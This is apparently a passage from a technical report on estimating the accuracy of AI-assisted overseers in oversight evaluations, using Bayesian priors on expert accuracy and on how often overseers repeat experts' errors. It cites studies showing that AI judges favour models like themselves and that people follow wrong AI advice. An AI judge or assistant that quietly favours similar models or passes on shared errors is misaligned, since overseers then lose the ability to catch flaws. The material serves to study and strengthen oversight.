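| Dependence that the clinicians expected | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| The clinicians' structure, with a random effect for severity | 0.25 | 0.64 |

Culture appears almost perfect when the model treats its agreement with the other sputum tests as independent confirmation. Once the model allows culture and the other tests to miss the same children, culture appears to miss about a third of cases. The clinicians couldn't have stated a covariance, but they knew which tests used the same sample, and using that knowledge changed the estimate considerably.

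### A question that a specialist can answer

Few specialists could give a sensible covariance or value of b, but they can picture a set of mistakes. An evaluator could ask:

"Of 20 answers the expert misjudged, how many would the overseer also misjudge?"

Dividing the answer by 20 gives p. The evaluator should ask about missed flaws and false alarms separately, because the reasons for them may differ. A persuasive argument could make both judges miss a flaw, while an expert may wrongly flag a sound answer because of a professional convention the overseer doesn't know.

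Using separate repeat rates for missed flaws and false alarms also affects the overall figure. In the running example, an expert whose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.85 makes 15 errors on flawed answers and 45 on sound ones. If the overseer repeats 60% of the missed flaws but only 20% of the false alarms, the overall p is 0.30 and the overseer's accuracy is 0.84. An evaluator who had asked only about missed flaws and applied the 60% to every error would have estimated that accuracy at 0.75.

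The panel needs to know what both judges see. Domain specialists can say which flaws their colleagues tend to miss, but they may not know which of these the AI tool would reveal. People who have watched overseers use the tool know more about what it reveals, so the panel should include both groups. If the evaluator has examples of past expert errors, showing them to the panel would make the question more concrete.

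The usual methods for combining answers and converting ranges apply here. If the panel answers between 4 and 12 of the 20, p ranges from 0.20 to 0.60. The rule from the *Strongyloides* study converts this range into a beta prior with α = 9.2 and β = 13.8. With expert accuracy at 0.85, the overseer's accuracy is 0.81 at the centre of the range and between 0.75 and 0.87 across it.

This prior is as informative as observing 23 expert errors. An expert who is wrong 15% of the time makes about 23 errors in judging 150 answers, so to learn as much from data, a team would need both the expert and the overseer to judge about 150 answers already known to be correct or incorrect.

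A second question provides a check: "Of 20 answers the expert judged correctly, how many would the overseer misjudge?" Call this share r. If p equals r, the expert's errors say nothing about the overseer's, so the judges err independently. On flawed answers,

covariance = expert sensitivity × (1 − expert sensitivity) × (p − r).

Suppose the panel's best answers are 8 out of 20 for the first question and 1 out of 20 for the second, so p is 0.40 and r is 0.05. With an expert accuracy of 0.85, the judges should disagree on 0.15 × 0.60 + 0.85 × 0.05, or about 13% of answers. They actually disagree on 22%, so at least one of the three figures must be wrong. The evaluator can take the discrepancy back to the panel before using any of them.

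Writing the model in terms of p and r also has a technical advantage. Any values between 0 and 1 are possible for both, whereas a prior on the covariance has limits that shift with the sensitivities. The evaluator can use the panel's prior for p and a flat prior for r, and calculate the overseer's sensitivity as

1 − (1 − expert sensitivity) × p − expert sensitivity × r.

The specificity follows in the same way from a separate p and r for sound answers.

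### Asking about expert accuracy and shared errors together

Beliefs about expert accuracy and shared errors are probably related, although analysts often choose a separate prior for each quantity. A panel might expect experts to do badly because the AI's wrong answers are persuasive. Those answers would probably mislead overseers too, so low expert accuracy would go with a high p. If the panel instead expects experts to do badly because they are rushed, the experts' extra errors would be lapses that an overseer has no particular reason to repeat.

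| | Expert accuracy 0.95 | Expert accuracy 0.85 | Expert accuracy 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| p = 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| p = 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.68 |

The table gives the overseer's accuracy in the running example. A lower expert accuracy always makes the overseer look better under independence, but makes it look worse when p is 0.70. If the panel thinks p would be 0.20 for experts who are right 95% of the time and 0.70 for experts who are right 75% of the time, the overseer's accuracy is 0.81 in the first case and 0.68 in the second. Separate priors on expert accuracy and p would also give weight to the combination in the top right corner, which this panel considers unlikely and where the overseer's accuracy is 0.93.

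The evaluator can check whether the rate of shared errors depends on expert accuracy by asking the first question twice, with a different accuracy each time. "Suppose experts turn out to be right on 95 of 100 answers like these. Of 20 answers they misjudged, how many would the overseer also misjudge? How many would it be if experts turn out to be right on only 75 of 100?" If the two estimates are similar, the evaluator can use separate priors for expert accuracy and shared errors.

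Allowing for shared errors also makes expert accuracies below 0.78 possible, which independence had ruled out in the running example. An expert who is right on 75% of the answers, or 300 out of 400, makes 100 errors. Since the judges disagree on only 88 answers, at least 12 of those errors must be shared, so p is at least 0.12. The corrected panel prior from earlier had about a sixth of its weight below 0.78, and the evaluator should no longer discard that weight.

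### Whether to allow negative values

Dendukuri and Joseph allowed only positive covariances because they considered these the most common in practice, but noted that the same approach works for negative ones. A negative covariance means the overseer is less likely to err where the expert erred than elsewhere. This could happen if the AI tool is good at what experts find hard. For example, an expert reading a long program might miss a bug that appears only when the program runs. An overseer whose tool runs the program would catch that bug but miss a subtle misuse of a statistical method.

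In the tuberculosis study, the clinicians expected the skin test to be positively related to the sputum tests in most children but negatively related in those with very severe infections. Wang and colleagues therefore let the covariances take either sign.

When both judges are accurate, the covariance can be only slightly negative. With sensitivities of 0.85 and 0.90, it can range from −0.015 to 0.085. In the running example, lowering p from 0.10 to 0 raises the overseer's accuracy only from 0.90 to 0.93. The range is wider when flaws are hard to find. With sensitivities of 0.60 and 0.65, it runs from −0.14 to 0.21.

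Excluding negative values also makes estimates less accurate when the judges are independent. The true correlation, zero, is then at the edge of the prior, so the estimate can only be too high. Cerullo and colleagues measured this effect in simulations where the true correlations were zero. With 300 people, the typical errors in sensitivity and specificity added up to 12 to 14 percentage points under priors that forced every correlation to be positive, compared with 8.8 under the independence model. Probit models with priors symmetric around zero did as well as the independence model. With 3,000 people, the 95% intervals from the positive-only priors contained the true value only 82 to 84% of the time.

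A symmetric prior may not be right for oversight either, because two people who read the same misleading answer are more likely to share errors than to avoid each other's. In the same simulations, symmetric priors did worse with 300 people than priors that forced the correlations to be positive, when all the true correlations were positive and sensitivities were moderate. A prior on p itself is a reasonable compromise, because it can put most of its weight on positive dependence and leave some on values of p below the overseer's usual error rate, where the covariance is negative. This prior allows for a panel member's answer of "none of the 20", and the evaluator can then ask what the overseer has that the expert lacks.

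## How often experts and AI-assisted overseers make the same mistakes

A panel needs evidence to estimate p, the share of an expert's errors that the overseer repeats. The ideal study would have an expert and an AI-assisted overseer judge the same answers, and establish the truth by some other method. The studies below instead compare two AI models, or a person and a model. Both comparisons are useful because an assisted overseer's errors come partly from their own judgement and partly from the assistant's.

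### Two models

Two accurate judges agree on most items simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced a measure that removes this effect, called chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA). A language model assigns a probability to each option in a multiple-choice question, and CAPA compares the probabilities from two models:

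observed agreement = model 1's probability × model 2's probability, summed over the options and averaged over the questions

chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) × the average of 1 ÷ (number of options − 1)

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the two models assign to the correct option. CAPA is 0 if the models agree as often as independent models with the same two accuracies would, and it rises towards 1 as their mistakes become more alike. Cohen's kappa doesn't adjust for accuracy, so two accurate judges with unrelated errors can have a high kappa.

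If each judge simply answers "flawed" or "sound", CAPA converts directly to p:

p = overseer's error rate + CAPA × (1 − chance agreement) ÷ (2 × expert's error rate).

If an expert is right 85% of the time and an overseer 90%, chance agreement is 0.78. A CAPA of 0.2 then corresponds to a p of 0.25, and a CAPA of 0.5 to a p of 0.47.

Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. They also had nine models judge, without an answer key, free-text answers from 39 others. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the team controlled for accuracy. For example, one version of Qwen judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although on the multiple-choice version the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%. An assistant that resembles the AI under review may therefore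 miss many of its flaws, and an overseer who trusts the assistant will miss them too. These missed flaws raise p only if the expert also tends to miss them.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. Across 349 models on another, it was 42%, compared with 13%. Pairs from the same company agreed more on their errors, and so did more accurate pairs, even when the models came from different companies.

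The 60% figure is more relevant to w, the share of an expert's multiple-choice errors that match the AI's answer. It suggests that models, at least, are much more likely to choose some wrong options than others. It is not p, because it only covers cases where both judges are wrong, and the unknown in an oversight evaluation is how often that happens. If the only possible answers are "flawed" and "sound", two judges who are both wrong always give the same verdict, so the rate would be 100% for any pair.

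Studies of numerical estimates avoid this problem because they record how far off each answer is. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 open-weight models 529 Fermi questions, which call for a rough estimate of an unfamiliar quantity. They averaged each model's errors on each question over many attempts, and these averages correlated at 0.83 between models. A few questions with extremely large or small answers inflated that figure, and measures less sensitive to them gave 0.64 to 0.67. Removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers changed the models' average error by only about 5%, so errors in the answer key weren't the main cause.

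In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions correlated at 0.77 on average. The paper cites a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Two people using different AI assistants may therefore have less independent opinions than two people working alone.

The hidden-score model from the previous section can translate a correlation into p. If the scores behind an expert's and an overseer's verdicts on flawed answers correlated at 0.65, and their sensitivities were 0.85 and 0.90, the overseer would repeat about 36% of the expert's misses. This is only an illustration, because errors in numerical estimates differ from hidden scores, and both of these judges are people.

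Overlap can be much higher for some kinds of error. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper alternative for scoring work against a rubric. On 84 of one decision model's most confident errors, three language models gave the same wrong score in 96% of their verdicts, compared with the 50% expected from how often they gave that score elsewhere. An evaluator who asks a panel to estimate p from a few striking mistakes may get a similarly inflated answer, so the examples should be a random sample of past expert errors.

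### A person and a model

There is good reason to expect people and models to err on different items. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) point out in *Complementary Vulnerabilities* that doctors make mistakes when they are tired and give too much weight to diagnoses they have seen recently. A language model has neither problem, but its accuracy can change when the same clinical facts appear in a different order. The paper also describes a study of 2,133 written cases by Zöller and colleagues, in which physicians' errors differed more from models' errors than different models' errors differed from one another.

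The best published counts come from *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026). The majority vote of 48 experts was wrong on 52 of 89 research pitches in management, and an ensemble of two fine-tuned models was also wrong on 20 of those 52 (38%). Independent errors would produce almost exactly this overlap, because the models were wrong on 37% of all the pitches, although the paper describes the two sets of errors as largely disjoint. With only 52 expert errors, the true share that the models repeat could be anywhere from about 26% to 52%.

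The figure is similar in radiology. *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models* (2023) compared radiologists' original reports on chest X-rays with AI-written ones. In two collections, 73% and 79% of the cases with errors had an error in only one of the two reports. The other 27% and 21% had errors in both, but p is higher than these percentages because it is a share of only the cases in which the expert made an error. If the radiologists and the AI made errors in equally many cases, p would be 0.43 in the first collection and 0.35 in the second. These figures overstate how often the mistakes were identical, because the two reports on a case may contain different errors.

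Low correlation doesn't guarantee a low p. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, showed 136 lay participants and four models authentic and AI-generated photographs of the kind people submit in legal disputes. They found that people's and models' errors were largely uncorrelated. On images from the strongest generator, people were right only 48.5% of the time, and the models detected just 5.9% of the fakes on average. The models missed so many fakes that they would have repeated about 89% of people's mistakes (45.6 of 51.5 percentage points) even if people had misjudged every fake the models caught.

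The same study shows why an evaluator should estimate p separately for missed flaws and false alarms. The models never called an authentic photograph fake, so they repeated none of the false alarms that people raised. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, explain more generally that the dependence between judges can differ between flawed and sound answers, because one kind may trigger the same hallucination or refusal in several models while the other does not.

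| Source | Judges compared | Share of the first judge's errors that the second repeats | Share if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LLMs learn scientific taste* | Expert majority and two-model ensemble | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| *Consensus, dissensus and synergy* | Radiologists and AI, counting any error in a report | 0.35–0.43, if both err equally often | Not known |
| Tan and colleagues | Lay people and models, hardest fakes only | At least 0.89 | 0.94 |
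| Recchia and colleagues | Two clinicians who had read the same AI answer | About 0.63 | Below 0.50 |

None of these rows compares an expert with an AI-assisted overseer. The last row is probably the closest, because both judges were people who could see an AI's argument, but both were also clinicians.

Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals collect such counts before they adopt an AI tool. A hospital would record each clinician's diagnosis before showing them the model's, and count how often both were wrong. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, clinicians are wrong on 95, and the model is also wrong on 15 of those, so p is about 0.16. The model is wrong on 7.5% of all cases, so the overlap is about twice what we would expect if their errors were independent.

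An audit of that size is too small to show that errors are independent. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if the overlap exceeds 1.2 times the rate expected if errors were independent, and calculate that a pair with independent errors would pass in only 3% of audits of 1,000 cases. But a prior on p requires much less precision. Fifteen shared errors out of 95 put p between about 0.10 and 0.24. In the running example, with expert accuracy at 0.85, the overseer's accuracy varies by only 4 percentage points across that range.

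### Hard items and shared false beliefs

The most familiar reason for shared errors is that some items are hard for everyone. Amoei and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested 27 independently written versions of a program on a million inputs each. The versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Amoei and colleagues also cite a mammogram study by Jiang and colleagues, in which lesions that were difficult for radiologists were also difficult for AI.

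In the earlier example of flaws that vary in visibility, the overseer repeated about 29% of the expert's misses. Differences in difficulty alone can therefore produce a p of about 0.3, even when the overseer and expert have never seen each other's work.

A false belief that both judges hold has a stronger effect. If a textbook gives an outdated dose, an expert who learned from it may accept an AI answer that repeats the dose. The assistant may have learned from the same text and advise the overseer to accept the answer too. On items like this, p, the probability that the overseer repeats the expert's error, could be close to 1. If a fifth of the expert's errors were of this kind and the overseer repeated all of them, plus 20% of the others, p would be 0.36 overall.

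Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, built a statistical model for checking labels when human and AI reviewers may share a bias. Each reviewer either supports or opposes an existing label. The log-odds of support are w for a correct label and −w for a wrong one, and an active bias in favour of the label adds d. If w is 1, unbiased reviewers support 73% of correct labels and 27% of wrong ones. With the same w and a d of 2, biased reviewers support 73% of wrong labels, the same rate at which unbiased reviewers support correct ones. That level of support could therefore mean either that the label is correct or that the reviewers share a bias towards a wrong one.

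An analyst who assumes the reviewers are independent will then become increasingly certain of a wrong label as reviews accumulate. The JABER model allows for both explanations. Suppose the analyst starts 85% confident in a label and thinks there is a 30% chance that the bias is active. If the label is wrong and the bias is active, the analyst's confidence levels off at about 93%, however many reviews come in. To make further progress, the analyst needs a different kind of evidence, such as a new label from someone less exposed to the bias.

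Yang and colleagues tested this with fact-checking claims and AI reviewers. In one case, they gave two reviewers a background text that put the publication date of *The Hobbit* one day too late. Both reviewers supported a false claim about the date. A third model, which looked up its own evidence instead of receiving the text, restored the correct label.

JABER's measurements of overlap also compare models with models. On a set of 98 deliberately misleading pairs of responses, later AI judges supported the first judge's choice 68.8% of the time when it was right and 68.5% when it was wrong. Their agreement therefore provided almost no information about whether the choice was correct, though the second figure is rough because only 18 of the first choices were wrong. JABER is better evidence for how shared bias works than for how common it is between experts and overseers.

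### Overseers who follow the assistant

An assisted overseer sometimes follows the assistant and sometimes relies on their own judgement. Consider only the items on which the expert is wrong. Let d be the share of these on which the overseer follows the assistant, m the share on which the assistant is wrong, and h the share on which the overseer would be wrong alone. If the decision to follow doesn't depend on whether the advice is right,

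p = d × m + (1 − d) × h.

Suppose the assistant makes 25% of the expert's errors, and the overseer working alone would make 45% of them. If the overseer follows the assistant on 70% of the items the expert got wrong, p is 0.31. If the overseer always follows the assistant, p falls to 0.25. Relying heavily on an assistant can therefore reduce the errors an overseer shares with the expert, although it may add errors on items the expert got right.

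People often follow wrong advice. In Recchia and colleagues' study of medical exam questions, one clinician chose GPT-4's option on at least 54% of the questions that GPT-4 got wrong according to the answer key, though the clinician might sometimes have chosen the same option anyway. In a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, described by Amoei and colleagues, incorrect AI recommendations lowered physicians' accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points, even though the physicians had 20 hours of training in using AI. The second figure is lower partly because it measures lost accuracy, which excludes cases the physicians would have got wrong without the advice. Most overseers in a sandwiching study know less about the subject than these physicians, so they may find wrong advice harder to reject.

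The person can also influence the assistant. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial by Everett and colleagues with a later analysis of 58 cases. When the model answered after the clinician, it reproduced all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when it answered first. An overseer who gives the assistant their view before asking for advice may get that view back. The assistant then does little to correct the overseer's mistakes, including those the expert also makes.

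### Experts who use an assistant too

The expert may also have used AI to produce the label. If the expert and the overseer consult the same assistant, they will usually get the same advice, even if they ask separately. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had each of seven open-weight models judge the same answers ten times. On the set where half the answers were correct, repeated judgments of the same answer correlated at 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgments carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

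Experts and overseers would share somewhat fewer mistakes if they used different AI assistants. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that single attempts at a Fermi question had a correlation of 0.91 when both answers came from the same model and 0.59 when they came from different models. In the JABER experiments, on a test of how well answers followed instructions, models from the same family as the first judge were about 18 percentage points more likely to persist with its error than models from another family.

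With a shared assistant, let g be the share of the expert's errors on which the assistant was also wrong. Let q be the share of those that the overseer repeats, and k the share of the expert's remaining errors that the overseer repeats. Then

p = g × q + (1 − g) × k.

If the assistant was wrong on 65% of the expert's errors, and the overseer repeats 80% of those and 20% of the rest, p is 0.59. The value of q could well be higher than the 54% in the medical exam study, because it covers only cases where the expert was also wrong, and wrong advice tends to be more persuasive in those cases.

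Evaluators may not know whether their experts used AI. Telling experts not to use it is weak evidence that they all complied, especially if they label at home and each item takes a long time. Evaluators can ask experts to disclose AI use for each label, without penalty, or have them work on a computer that blocks it. If neither is possible, the prior on p should allow for some hidden use. Suppose p is 0.30 for labels experts made alone and 0.60 for labels they made with the overseer's assistant. If 30% of the expert errors come from assisted labels, the overall p is 0.39.

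### Suggested ranges for p

The ranges below are the author's own judgement. They are for overseers who know less than the experts and use an assistant about as accurate as the experts. They apply to all of an expert's errors taken together.

| Design | Suggested 95% range for p | Centre | Beta prior (α, β) | Overseer accuracy if the expert's is 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts label without AI | 0.10–0.50 | 0.30 | 6, 14 | 0.84 (0.78–0.90) |
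| Experts use the overseer's assistant | 0.40–0.80 | 0.60 | 13.8, 9.2 | 0.75 (0.69–0.81) |

The last column applies each range to the running example, where the overseer and the expert agree on 78% of answers.

For experts who work without AI, the lower end of 0.10 is about what independent errors would give if the overseer were right 90% of the time. A lower value would require an assistant that is unusually good at what experts find hard. The centre is close to the figures from two examples, 0.29 for hard items and 0.31 for an overseer who follows advice 70% of the time. The two studies with usable counts for experts and models gave slightly higher figures, from 0.35 to 0.43. But the models in the first study were wrong on over a third of the items, and the second study counted any error in the same report as shared. The upper end of 0.50 allows for misconceptions common to the expert,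 the assistant and the overseer.

For experts who use the same assistant as the overseer, the centre of 0.60 comes from the formula with g, q and k, and is close to the 0.63 for two clinicians who had read the same AI answer. At the lower end, the assistant was wrong in only half of the cases the expert got wrong, and the overseer repeated the error in 70% of those. At the upper end, experts and overseers both accept most of what the assistant tells them. If the experts use a different assistant from the overseer's, a centre of about 0.50 seems reasonable.

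The ranges differ enough to affect the main conclusion. With expert accuracy at 0.85, the overseer is more accurate than the expert only if p is below about 0.27. Values that low are quite possible if the experts worked alone, but they fall outside the suggested range if the experts used the overseer's assistant. Using an assistant may also change the experts' accuracy, so an evaluator who allows it needs a new prior for expert accuracy too.

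An evaluator should move either range up if the items are unusually hard or the flaws come with persuasive arguments, and down if the assistant can check answers in ways the expert can't, such as running a program. Each prior carries only as much information as about 20 expert errors.

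## How far the result depends on the prior, and how to check it

An evaluator who has a prior for expert accuracy and another for shared errors can work out what they imply about the overseer. In the running example, where the overseer and the expert agree on 78% of answers,

overseer accuracy = 0.78 + (1 − e)(1 − 2p),

where e is the expert's accuracy and p is the share of the expert's errors that the overseer repeats. The table uses two plausible values for each.

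| | p = 0.1 | p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| e = 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| e = 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.77 |

How much each prior matters depends on the other. If expert accuracy is 0.80 instead of 0.95, the overseer's accuracy is 12 points higher when p is 0.1 but 3 points lower when p is 0.6. Expert accuracy makes no difference when p is 0.5, so an evaluator who is confident that p lies between 0.4 and 0.6 doesn't need a precise prior on expert accuracy. In that range, any expert accuracy above 0.80 puts the overseer's accuracy within 4 points of 0.78.

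Similarly, p hardly matters when experts are almost always right. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.6 lowers the overseer's accuracy by 20 points if experts are right 80% of the time, but by only 1 point if they are right 99% of the time.

### One analysis with several priors

A full analysis uses distributions instead of single values. For expert accuracy, it can use the panel prior corrected for overconfidence, which has a mean of 0.84 (α = 29.7, β = 5.7). For p, it can use the range suggested for experts who label without AI, centred on 0.30 (α = 6, β = 14). A computer draws a value from each prior, draws an agreement rate from the sampling uncertainty around 0.78, and applies the formula. It discards combinations that the data rule out, such as a low expert accuracy with few shared errors.

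Over many draws, the overseer's accuracy averages 0.84, with a 95% range of about 0.76 to 0.94. There is about a 40% chance that it is at least 0.85. The prior on p alone would give the estimate a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for the prior on expert accuracy and 2.1 for sampling error. With 40,000 answers instead of 400, the range would be only about a tenth narrower.

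The evaluator can then repeat the analysis with priors from other sources. The table below adds two, one from the panel's uncorrected answer and one from the adjudication record in which a third reviewer also checked 100 items that the first two had agreed on. It treats all three priors as if they described the same experts.

| Source of the prior on expert accuracy | Beta prior (α, β) | Overseer accuracy if experts label without AI (p near 0.30) | Overseer accuracy if experts use the overseer's assistant (p near 0.60) |
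|---|---|---|---|
| Panel, uncorrected | 86.8, 9.6 | 0.82 (0.76–0.89) | 0.76 (0.70–0.82) |
| Panel, corrected | 29.7, 5.7 | 0.84 (0.76–0.94) | 0.75 (0.66–0.82) |
| Adjudication record | 196, 34 | 0.84 (0.77–0.91) | 0.75 (0.68–0.82) |

Changing the source of expert accuracy moves the estimate by at most about 2 points, while changing the prior on p moves it by 6 to 10 points. The chance that the overseer's accuracy is at least 0.85 is between 17% and 40% in the first column of results and about 1% or less in the second. This evaluator should put more effort into finding out whether the experts used AI than into refining the panel's estimate.

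Similar results from different sources are reassuring only if the sources are independent. A panel that had already read the adjudication record would repeat any faults in it, and rerunning the analysis would not reveal them.

Many analysts use flat priors for the comparison. *Low diagnostic performance of thick blood smears of 50 µl*, a study of tests for a parasitic worm, specified three versions of its model: one with informative priors throughout, one with flat priors, and one with an informative prior only for prevalence. If the results change, the priors matter, which an analyst with a nonidentifiable model should already expect. The change doesn't show which prior is wrong, and flat priors don't represent anyone's beliefs. Trying priors that informed sceptics hold is more useful, as in the refugee survey with separate analyses for pessimists and optimists.

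### Simulating the data that a prior predicts

A prior predictive check compares the study's data with data simulated from the prior. Dendukuri, Rahme and colleagues (2004), in *Bayesian Sample Size Determination for Prevalence and Diagnostic Test Studies*, simulated such data to choose sample sizes, and the same steps work for a check. They drew the prevalence and both tests' error rates from the priors, calculated the probability of each of the four possible combinations of test results, and drew a set of counts from those probabilities. An evaluator can repeat these steps thousands of times to see how unusual the real counts are under the prior.

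For the agreement rate alone, this extends the earlier check from a panel's best answers for p and r (the share of the expert's correct verdicts on which the overseer errs) to whole distributions. Suppose a panel expects experts to be right on 90% of answers (α = 86.8, β = 9.6), p to be about 0.30 (α = 6, β = 14), and r to be about 0.05 (α = 5, β = 95). About 95% of the simulated agreement rates then fall between 0.81 and 0.94, and fewer than 1 in 100 are as low as the observed 0.78.

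Statisticians call this a prior-data conflict. At least one of the panel's beliefs is probably wrong, but the check can't show which. If the panel is wrong about expert accuracy, the true value would have to be about 0.74, and the overseer's accuracy would be 0.88. If it is wrong about r, the true value would be about 0.17, and the overseer's accuracy would be 0.82. Adjusting whichever prior is easiest to change, instead of going back to the panel, would be an arbitrary choice between these answers.

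A prior can also pass the check and still be badly wrong. One evaluator might expect an e of 0.80, a p of 0.1 and an r of 0.05, while another expects 0.95, 0.6 and 0.21. Both predict an agreement rate of 78%, but the first would conclude that the overseer is right 94% of the time and the second 77%. A flat prior on r makes the check even weaker because, with e at 0.84 and p at 0.30, it allows any agreement rate from 5% to 89%.

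The evaluator should compare all four counts, because two priors that predict the same agreement may predict different numbers of flags. The prior based on GPQA scores, for example, predicted far too many expert flags.

Another check simulates data from the posterior instead. Rahman and colleagues used a posterior predictive p-value and a general measure of model fit to assess whether their priors fitted the brucellosis test results. This is a weaker test of the prior because the posterior already reflects the data. In the running example, a perfect expert with a mediocre overseer and a mediocre expert with a perfect overseer would both pass because they both reproduce the counts exactly.

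### Estimates that stay close to their priors

Comparing each posterior with its prior shows which quantities the analysis has changed, but the comparison is easy to misread. Singhla, Tankaew and Sthitmatee (2020), in *Validation of a Novel ELISA for the Diagnosis of Hemorrhagic Septicemia*, evaluated two antibody tests for a bacterial disease of cattle, a new ELISA and an older hemagglutination test, on 1,236 dairy cows from 44 farms in Thailand. Their model allowed the tests' errors to be correlated, so it had seven unknowns, while the data supplied only three independent numbers.

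| | Most likely value in the prior | Estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| ELISA sensitivity | 92.1% | 90.5% (83.2–95.4%) |
| ELISA specificity | 71.9% | 70.8% (60.8–79.8%) |
| Older test's sensitivity | 36.0% | 77.0% (70.8–84.1%) |
| Older test's specificity | 58.2% | 51.1% (36.8–66.3%) |
| Prevalence | 35.7% | 71.7% (62.7–82.6%) |

Estimates stay close to their priors when the data carry little information. That seems a more likely explanation for Singhla and colleagues' ELISA estimates than the one they suggested, which was that the priors fitted the data. The ELISA was positive for 74% of the cows that were positive on the older test and for 70% of those that were negative. Because one test's result hardly predicted the other's, the counts provided very little information about the accuracy of either. The new estimates largely repeat the ELISA priors, which matched figures from an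 earlier validation on control samples.

A prior predictive check would have shown that the priors matched the data poorly. At the most likely prior values, about 40% of the cows should have tested positive on the older test and 51% on the ELISA, but the actual figures were 70% and 73%. Because so many cows tested positive, the model's estimates of both the prevalence and the older test's sensitivity were roughly double their prior values.

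The data fit another explanation equally well, in which prevalence was 36%, in line with the prior, and both tests gave many false positives. With a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 38% for the ELISA, and 77% and 35% for the older test, this explanation reproduces every count to within three cows, even if the tests' errors are independent. It conflicts with the prior on the ELISA's specificity, while the published explanation conflicts with the prior on prevalence. The published result therefore depends on how narrow each prior was.

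Singhla and colleagues also replaced the priors with uniform ones and checked whether any estimate changed by more than 20%. The only major change was in the older test's specificity, which fell from 52.3% to 33.1%, close to its value in the alternative explanation. They concluded that the model was robust, and argued that the lower figure only strengthened the case that the ELISA was the better test. But they seem to have replaced one prior at a time, in which case the remaining priors could have kept most of the estimates from changing much. An evaluator should also change several priors at once, especially those that could compensate for each other, such as the priors for expert accuracy and p.

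They also cited good convergence, meaning that repeated runs of the sampling algorithm settled on the same distribution. This shows that the algorithm calculated the posterior correctly from the chosen prior, but it could converge just as well if that prior were wrong.

In an oversight evaluation too, an estimate of expert accuracy that barely differs from its prior is still an assumption. A large change also needs careful interpretation, because it may depend on the priors for other quantities. In the cattle study, the data doubled the prevalence estimate, but only in combination with the ELISA priors.

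### What the STARD-BLCM guideline asks for

*Reporting guidelines for diagnostic accuracy studies that use Bayesian latent class models* summarises STARD-BLCM, a checklist for reporting studies that use these models to measure the accuracy of tests. Under the checklist, researchers should report and justify the details of the priors in both the main analysis and the sensitivity analysis. They should also describe the model and its assumptions, and define the condition that the model is meant to detect.

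The definition matters because the model infers the hidden condition from whatever the judges respond to. If the expert and the overseer both mark down badly written answers, the model's "flawed" group may include sound answers that are badly written. The table shows how an evaluator could apply the guideline to the running example.

| What to report | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Condition | An answer is flawed if its conclusion is wrong or a step in its argument fails, whatever its style |
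| Model | One group of answers and two judges whose errors may be related; nonidentifiable |
| Prior on expert accuracy | α = 29.7, β = 5.7; panel estimate, lowered by 6 points and widened after 20 seed questions |
| Prior on p | α = 6, β = 14; a judgement based on studies of people and models; experts worked without AI |
| Alternative priors | Uncorrected panel estimate, adjudication record, and p centred on 0.60 |
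| Sample size | 400 answers; a larger sample would narrow the result by about a tenth at most |

Researchers follow the guideline unevenly. Gomez-Buendia and colleagues found that the 25 animal tuberculosis studies they reviewed met 81% of the applicable items. Of the 14 published after the guideline, three attached the checklist and four more said they had followed it. Reporting is also incomplete in clinical trials. According to *Uptake of Bayesian robust information borrowing in Phase II clinical trials*, 73% of 37 articles justified their priors, but only 30% reported a sensitivity analysis and 57% gave the parameter values, which readers need to repeat the analysis.

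A study can comply with the guideline and still use a bad prior. The EQUATOR Network's *STARD-BLCM*, the guideline's entry in an online library, warns that reporting guidelines are not tools for judging a study's design or quality. Reporting guidelines do make it easier for others to find faults. Singhla and colleagues published their priors and all four counts, which gives a reader enough information to find the alternative explanation.

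### What more data would add

More data of the same kind reduce uncertainty only up to a limit, which an evaluator can calculate in advance. For the planned *Strongyloides* survey, Dendukuri and colleagues found that even if an unlimited number of refugees were tested, the 95% interval for prevalence would still be 0.26 wide on average using serology alone and 0.20 using both tests.

They also considered a study that would measure a new chlamydia test against culture, which misses about 30% of infections but almost never gives a false positive. The study would need 492 people to estimate the new test's sensitivity with a 95% interval 0.2 wide, but even 100,000 would not be enough to estimate its specificity that precisely. As with the cholera dipstick, when the new test detects an infection that culture missed, the result looks like a false positive. By the same reasoning, an overseer's specificity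 is especially hard to measure when the experts miss many flaws.

Adding more expert labels on the same items doesn't necessarily remove the need for priors. *Diagnostic sensitivity of formalin-fixed faecal microscopy for the detection of soil-transmitted helminths* used three methods that all rely on finding worm eggs under a microscope. Its model allowed every pair of methods to share errors, so it needed outside information on at least six quantities. An evaluator using three experts with the same training could need the same amount of outside information, because those experts could also share errors.

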